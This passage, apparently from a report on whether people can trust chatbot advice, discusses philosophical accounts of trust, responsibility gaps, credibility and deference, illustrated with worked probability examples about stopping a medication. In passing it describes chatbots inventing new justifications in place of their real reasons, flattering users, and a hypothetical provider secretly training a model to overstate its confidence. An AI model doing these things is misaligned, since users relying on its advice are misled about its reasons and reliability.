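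| **What the model's provider pays** | Legal costs and any settlements or damages | Usually nothing for wrong advice | Usually nothing for wrong advice |

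## Can an adviser that cannot be held to account be trusted?

A user who can't recover her losses may also find that nobody owes her an explanation or an apology. She can confront a friend who lies to her about a medicine, and he owes her both, but it is unclear who owes her anything when a chatbot produces the same falsehood. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should trust a chatbot, however accurate it is. Whether they are right depends on what trust involves, but for someone deciding whether to act on advice, the answer may matter less than it seems.

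### A stopped clock and a lying friend

So far, this report has used "trust" to mean an attitude towards an adviser. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes research on people and machines that uses the word in the same way. In this sense, a person can trust a chatbot much as she trusts a doctor.

Many philosophers use the word "trust" more narrowly. Much of their discussion starts from Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, which defines trust as reliance on someone's good will. Baier mentions the neighbours of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. A stopped clock likewise disappoints its owner but does not betray her as a lying friend would. Baier also allows for a milder failure, letting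 someone down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignore this possibility. An accountant who makes a careless mistake, for example, may let her client down without betraying him.

Good will may not be necessary for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that people seem to trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well. The philosopher Katherine Hawley proposed instead that trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who often brings too much lunch to work, so that a colleague gets the leftovers. The colleague relies on the leftovers but can't complain if there are none one day. If the two had planned to eat together, he could reasonably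 feel betrayed and expect an apology. A pharmacist has such a commitment to all her customers, including those she dislikes.

A clock has no good will and no commitments, and today's chatbots probably have none either. But the disagreement over whether they can be trusted is partly about what "trust" means. The philosopher Paul Faulkner uses "predictive trust" for relying on someone while believing they will do what you need, and distinguishes it from the kind of trust that someone can betray. The woman with the medicine can trust an accurate chatbot in the predictive sense without making a mistake, but she would be wrong to think that it recommends stopping her pills because it cares about her.

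The stricter kind of trust isn't always useful to the woman anyway, because it seems incompatible with a lot of checking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home but then secretly follows him all the way, and so no longer trusts him. But over a wide range of probabilities, her best choice was to ring the pharmacist. Checking a chatbot's answer also offends nobody, whereas checking a friend's word can hurt the friend, which adds to the burden of checking, k.

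### Who answers for a chatbot's statements?

Some philosophers think that asserting something means answering for its truth. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr gives the example of telling someone that a bank is open on Sundays. The speaker is responsible to that listener, not to the public, for the statement being true and for having a good reason to make it. If the statement is false, the listener can demand an excuse or an apology.

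People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it and remain open to questions about it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an online essay, argues that a language model's text offers neither. Commenters objected that this goes too far, and they are partly right, since users keep track of which chatbots are accurate and can ask as many follow-up questions as they like. But a chatbot has no interest of its own in its reputation, and when a user asks why it gave an answer, it may produce a new justification instead of the real reason.

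Löhr argues that this creates a "responsibility gap", a situation in which people would normally hold someone responsible but nobody is a suitable candidate. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say it could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned. Löhr thinks the gap with chatbots is that nobody owes this particular listener the truth.

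One obvious reply is that the company answers for its system, and several philosophers hold that a chatbot speaks on behalf of the people or company behind it, as a spokesman does. Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. She tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, because a learning system is supposed to make mistakes at first. Löhr concludes that Amazon doesn't owe her an apology. Since Alexa seems unable to owe her one either, he argues that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots don't really assert anything.

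This argument excuses Amazon too easily. The company chose to sell an assistant that would make mistakes while it learned, and could have kept it away from ovens until it was reliable. People often hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite she couldn't have predicted. The argument is even weaker for most chatbots people now ask for advice, because the underlying model usually doesn't change during a conversation, even if the system keeps notes about the user.

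A more practical difficulty is that accountability for AI advice is split between the chatbot and its provider. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls an agent accountable if a forum, such as a regulator, can ask it for information about its actions, discuss them with it, and sanction it. A user can question a chatbot at length but can't penalise it. A court can penalise the provider, but the provider may be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer. With a human doctor, a patient can usually get an explanation from the same person she can report to a medical board.

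Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups such as companies. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that people who believe in group trust have to argue for it, and does so with an account based on commitments. If he is right, a user's trust in a provider can be misplaced only where the provider has committed itself to something. Providers' terms disclaim any promise of accuracy, so an honest error by the chatbot may only disappoint the user. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they intend their models not to overstate their confidence. If either company secretly trained its chatbot to sound surer than it was, users would have good reason to feel betrayed.

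### Usually right, but easily wrong

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that chatbots deserve neither the trust people place in each other nor the trust they place in objects. In his view, an informant deserves the first kind of trust only if she believes what she says. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils should rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they discovered what she believed. He argues that a chatbot can't believe its own words because it doesn't understand them, so it is closer to an instrument such as a thermometer than to a person who lies.

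The example of the teacher shows why an adviser's beliefs matter little to whether people can rely on its advice. Her pupils learn accurate biology whatever she believes, and a patient can likewise learn the right dose from an AI system that has no beliefs.

Pritchard also argues that people should rely on an object only if the outcome they want is "safe", meaning that it couldn't easily fail to happen. He would call a parachute reliable but unsafe if it opened 99% of the time but came close to failing on every jump. He argues that generative AI is similar, because it usually gives accurate answers but can easily produce false ones in surprising ways. For example, a change to an image too small for a person to see can make a system describe it completely wrongly.

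The parachute is a misleading example, because a 1% chance of death is far too high whatever causes it. Suppose a skydiver must choose between two designs that each fail once in 100 jumps. One barely opens even when it works, while the other opens firmly except for the one in 100 that has a hidden tear. The risk on a single jump is the same, so he has no reason to prefer either. Pritchard points out that a reserve parachute makes the outcome safe. It also makes survival much more probable, since two parachutes that fail independently will both fail only once in 10,000 jumps.

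Near misses suggest that a good record may not last when conditions change. A parachute that barely opens in warm weather may fail in the cold. Similarly, if a chatbot's recommendation changes when the woman rewords her question or adds a minor detail, she should lower her estimate of p. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) develops this idea into four tiers of tests, which distinguish recommendations supported only under some versions of a case from those supported under every version of it, or even beyond that case.

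Such tests are more informative than an overall judgment of generative AI. A leading chatbot is very unlikely to get the capital of France wrong, but it could easily be wrong about a rare drug interaction. Pritchard says chatbots make such errors because they are indifferent to the truth, and cites how readily they withdraw false statements when users object. That seems too strong, since Kumaran and colleagues found that models abstain more often when their internal confidence is low.

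### Credibility without good will

Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, proposes credibility as a standard that an adviser can meet without good will. For a human expert, credibility means knowing the field and being truthful. Löschke thinks that expert systems should be credible as well as trustworthy, which he understands as being reliable and fitting ethical values.

Trustworthy and credible advisers may give different advice. A trustworthy adviser considers everything that affects a person's good and may try to settle what she should do, while a credible one supplies the relevant facts from a particular field and leaves the decision to her. A friend who is a doctor might consider the woman's job, her money worries and her fear of hospitals. A credible chatbot would estimate the chance that she can stop her pills safely. Credible advice suits the reliance threshold because a chatbot may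 be able to estimate p, while B and L depend on what she values.

A chatbot can't be truthful in the way a person is, so Löschke replaces truthfulness with three rules for designers. A chatbot should not nudge people towards a course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or claim expertise it lacks. Users can partly test for flattery by asking a question with the opposite slant, and for false expertise by comparing the chatbot's stated confidence with results. The rule against nudging goes too far if developers take it literally, because a chatbot should urge someone with chest pain to go to hospital.

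For a single decision in which a user knows p, B and L, reliability is all she needs from an adviser, because the threshold doesn't depend on whether the adviser could betray her. Löschke disagrees that reliability is enough, because advice is supposed to give people reasons. Reasons are useful when p is uncertain. If the chatbot explains that it recommends stopping because most people with her illness do well without the medicine, she may realise that her own case is unusual. A bare recommendation wouldn't help her notice this, even if it were reliable on average.

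An adviser who feels answerable can also limit the harm their mistakes do. A pharmacist who later realises that she gave bad advice can ring the patient. If such calls prevented the harm from half of all wrong recommendations, the average loss L would fall from 900 to 450, and the woman's threshold would fall from 0.9 to about 0.82. Most chatbots don't contact users to correct an earlier answer, but a provider could build one that did.

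### Should the AI's answer replace the user's own reasons?

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks how people should treat a system that really is more reliable than they are in some field. One answer is preemptionism, the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended this view for human experts. The main argument for it is that if the authority has a better track record than the person, mixing in the person's own judgement will tend to reduce accuracy.

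In the medicine example, suppose again that the chatbot is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. The chatbot is then right in about 68% of their disagreements. If the woman has no other evidence, she will be right most often by siding with the chatbot, so its track record is a good reason to choose its answer over the doctor's. But she can't use that track record alone to decide how sure to be. If she ignores the doctor's opinion, she will think the chatbot is 95% likely to be right and expect to gain 50 by stopping. But the chance is only about 68%, so stopping would lose her about 220 on average.

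A preemptionist could reply that the doctor is also an authority, so the woman shouldn't set the doctor's opinion aside. But her own evidence can also outweigh the chatbot's advice. Suppose she once tried to stop and it went badly, which neither adviser took into account. If such an experience is four times as common among people who can't safely stop as among those who can, the chance that the chatbot is right falls from 68% to about 35%. She should then side with the doctor even if both kinds of error would be equally bad for her.

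Preemptionism is more attractive for people who are bad at judging when to make exceptions, because overruling a better adviser more or less at random makes them less accurate. People do better to ignore a mere hunch, but they should use a relevant fact, if possible by telling the chatbot about it.

Lange rejects preemptionism partly because he thinks AI makes the view's usual problems worse. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. The system's errors are also harder to spot than a human expert's because it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt. And someone who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained answer no longer has any reasons she understands. The last two objections are stronger against a program that only labels X-rays than against a chatbot, which can express doubt and give reasons, though not always accurate ones.

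He defends a "total evidence" view, in which the AI's output is one reason among others. His rule has the user withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- She has a reason of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

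Otherwise, she defers. The table applies both views to the woman's choice, assuming that she can't reach a pharmacist and has no special evidence of her own. It includes a case with a less reliable doctor to show what happens when the chatbot is much better than the doctor.

| | Doctor right 90% of the time | Doctor right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the chatbot is right when they disagree** | 68% | 89% |
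| **Preemptionism** | Stop | Stop |
| **Lange's rule** | Withhold deference | Stop |
| **Best choice if L = 100** | Stop | Stop |
| **Best choice if L = 900** | Carry on | Carry on |

Lange's rule protects the woman from the worse mistake when the doctor is nearly as good as the chatbot. But a doctor who is right 70% of the time probably doesn't count as comparably reliable, so under the rule she would stop, even though 89% is still just below her 90% threshold. The rule would also make her too cautious with the better doctor if L were only 100.

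The rule has these problems because it has her decide whether to accept an answer without considering how bad a mistake would be. It also fits poorly with Lange's own view, because if none of the four conditions applies, the AI's output settles the question, as it does under preemptionism. To treat the output as one reason among others, she would combine it with the doctor's opinion and her own history to estimate p, then compare p with her threshold.

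Lange's view has an advantage that mainly concerns doctors. He worries that experts who always defer to AI will lose the skill to notice its errors. Their patients would also lose an independent opinion. When a doctor reaches her own view and it agrees with the chatbot's, the shared answer is right about 99.4% of the time. When she simply repeats the chatbot's answer, it is right only 95% of the time. A patient who wants a second opinion should therefore ask whether the doctor formed hers before consulting an AI.

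Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy in their field, continual checks on that accuracy, and ways for users to notice when something is wrong.

### Knowing that advice is right and acting on it

Pritchard also claims that a person can't come to know something merely by trusting a chatbot, although she can by checking its answer. He compares trusting a chatbot to concluding from the odds that your lottery ticket has lost. You would almost certainly be right, but Pritchard denies that you would know it, because the balls could easily have fallen differently. He adds that you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket because of the odds.

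The reliance threshold explains that reaction without any appeal to knowledge. Tearing up the ticket gains nothing, so B is zero and the threshold is 1. It makes no sense to destroy a ticket that might have won, however long the odds. Pritchard may be right about what the ticket holder knows, but it doesn't follow that people should never act on a probability.

Philosophers also disagree about whether higher stakes change what a person knows. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley imagines two women who want to deposit their pay on a Friday but find long queues at the bank. One remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. She seems to know that it will be open tomorrow if the deposit isn't urgent, but not if they need the money to pay an important bill, though her memory is just as good in both cases. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who defend a similar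 view, argue that if someone knows something, her evidence for it is good enough for her to act on it.

Their opponents think that knowledge depends on factors such as truth and evidence, and that higher stakes raise only the amount of evidence needed to act. Suppose two patients have the same evidence that stopping a medicine is 97% likely to be safe, and stopping is in fact safe. Each would gain 100 by stopping if it is safe. If it isn't, one would lose 100 and the other 9,900, so the first needs the probability of safety to be above 50% to justify stopping, and the second needs it to be above 99%. If the evidence is good enough for the first patient to know that stopping is safe, Stanley can say that the second doesn't know. His opponents would say that the second patient also knows but shouldn't yet act on it.

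Both views have awkward consequences. If Stanley is right, a patient who knows she can safely stop a medicine could lose that knowledge because her insurer no longer covers hospital bills. If the other view is right, she could truthfully say, "I know it's safe to stop, but I shouldn't stop until I've checked." The second consequence seems easier to accept, since people who know they have locked the front door may still sensibly check it before a long holiday.

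The patients should do the same thing on either view, so they don't need to settle the question. But asking "Do I know this?" can mislead someone who forgets to consider what happens if she is wrong. It can also make people wait too long. If the man with chest pain has a 5% chance of needing a hospital, nobody would say he knows he needs one, but he should go because his threshold is 1%.
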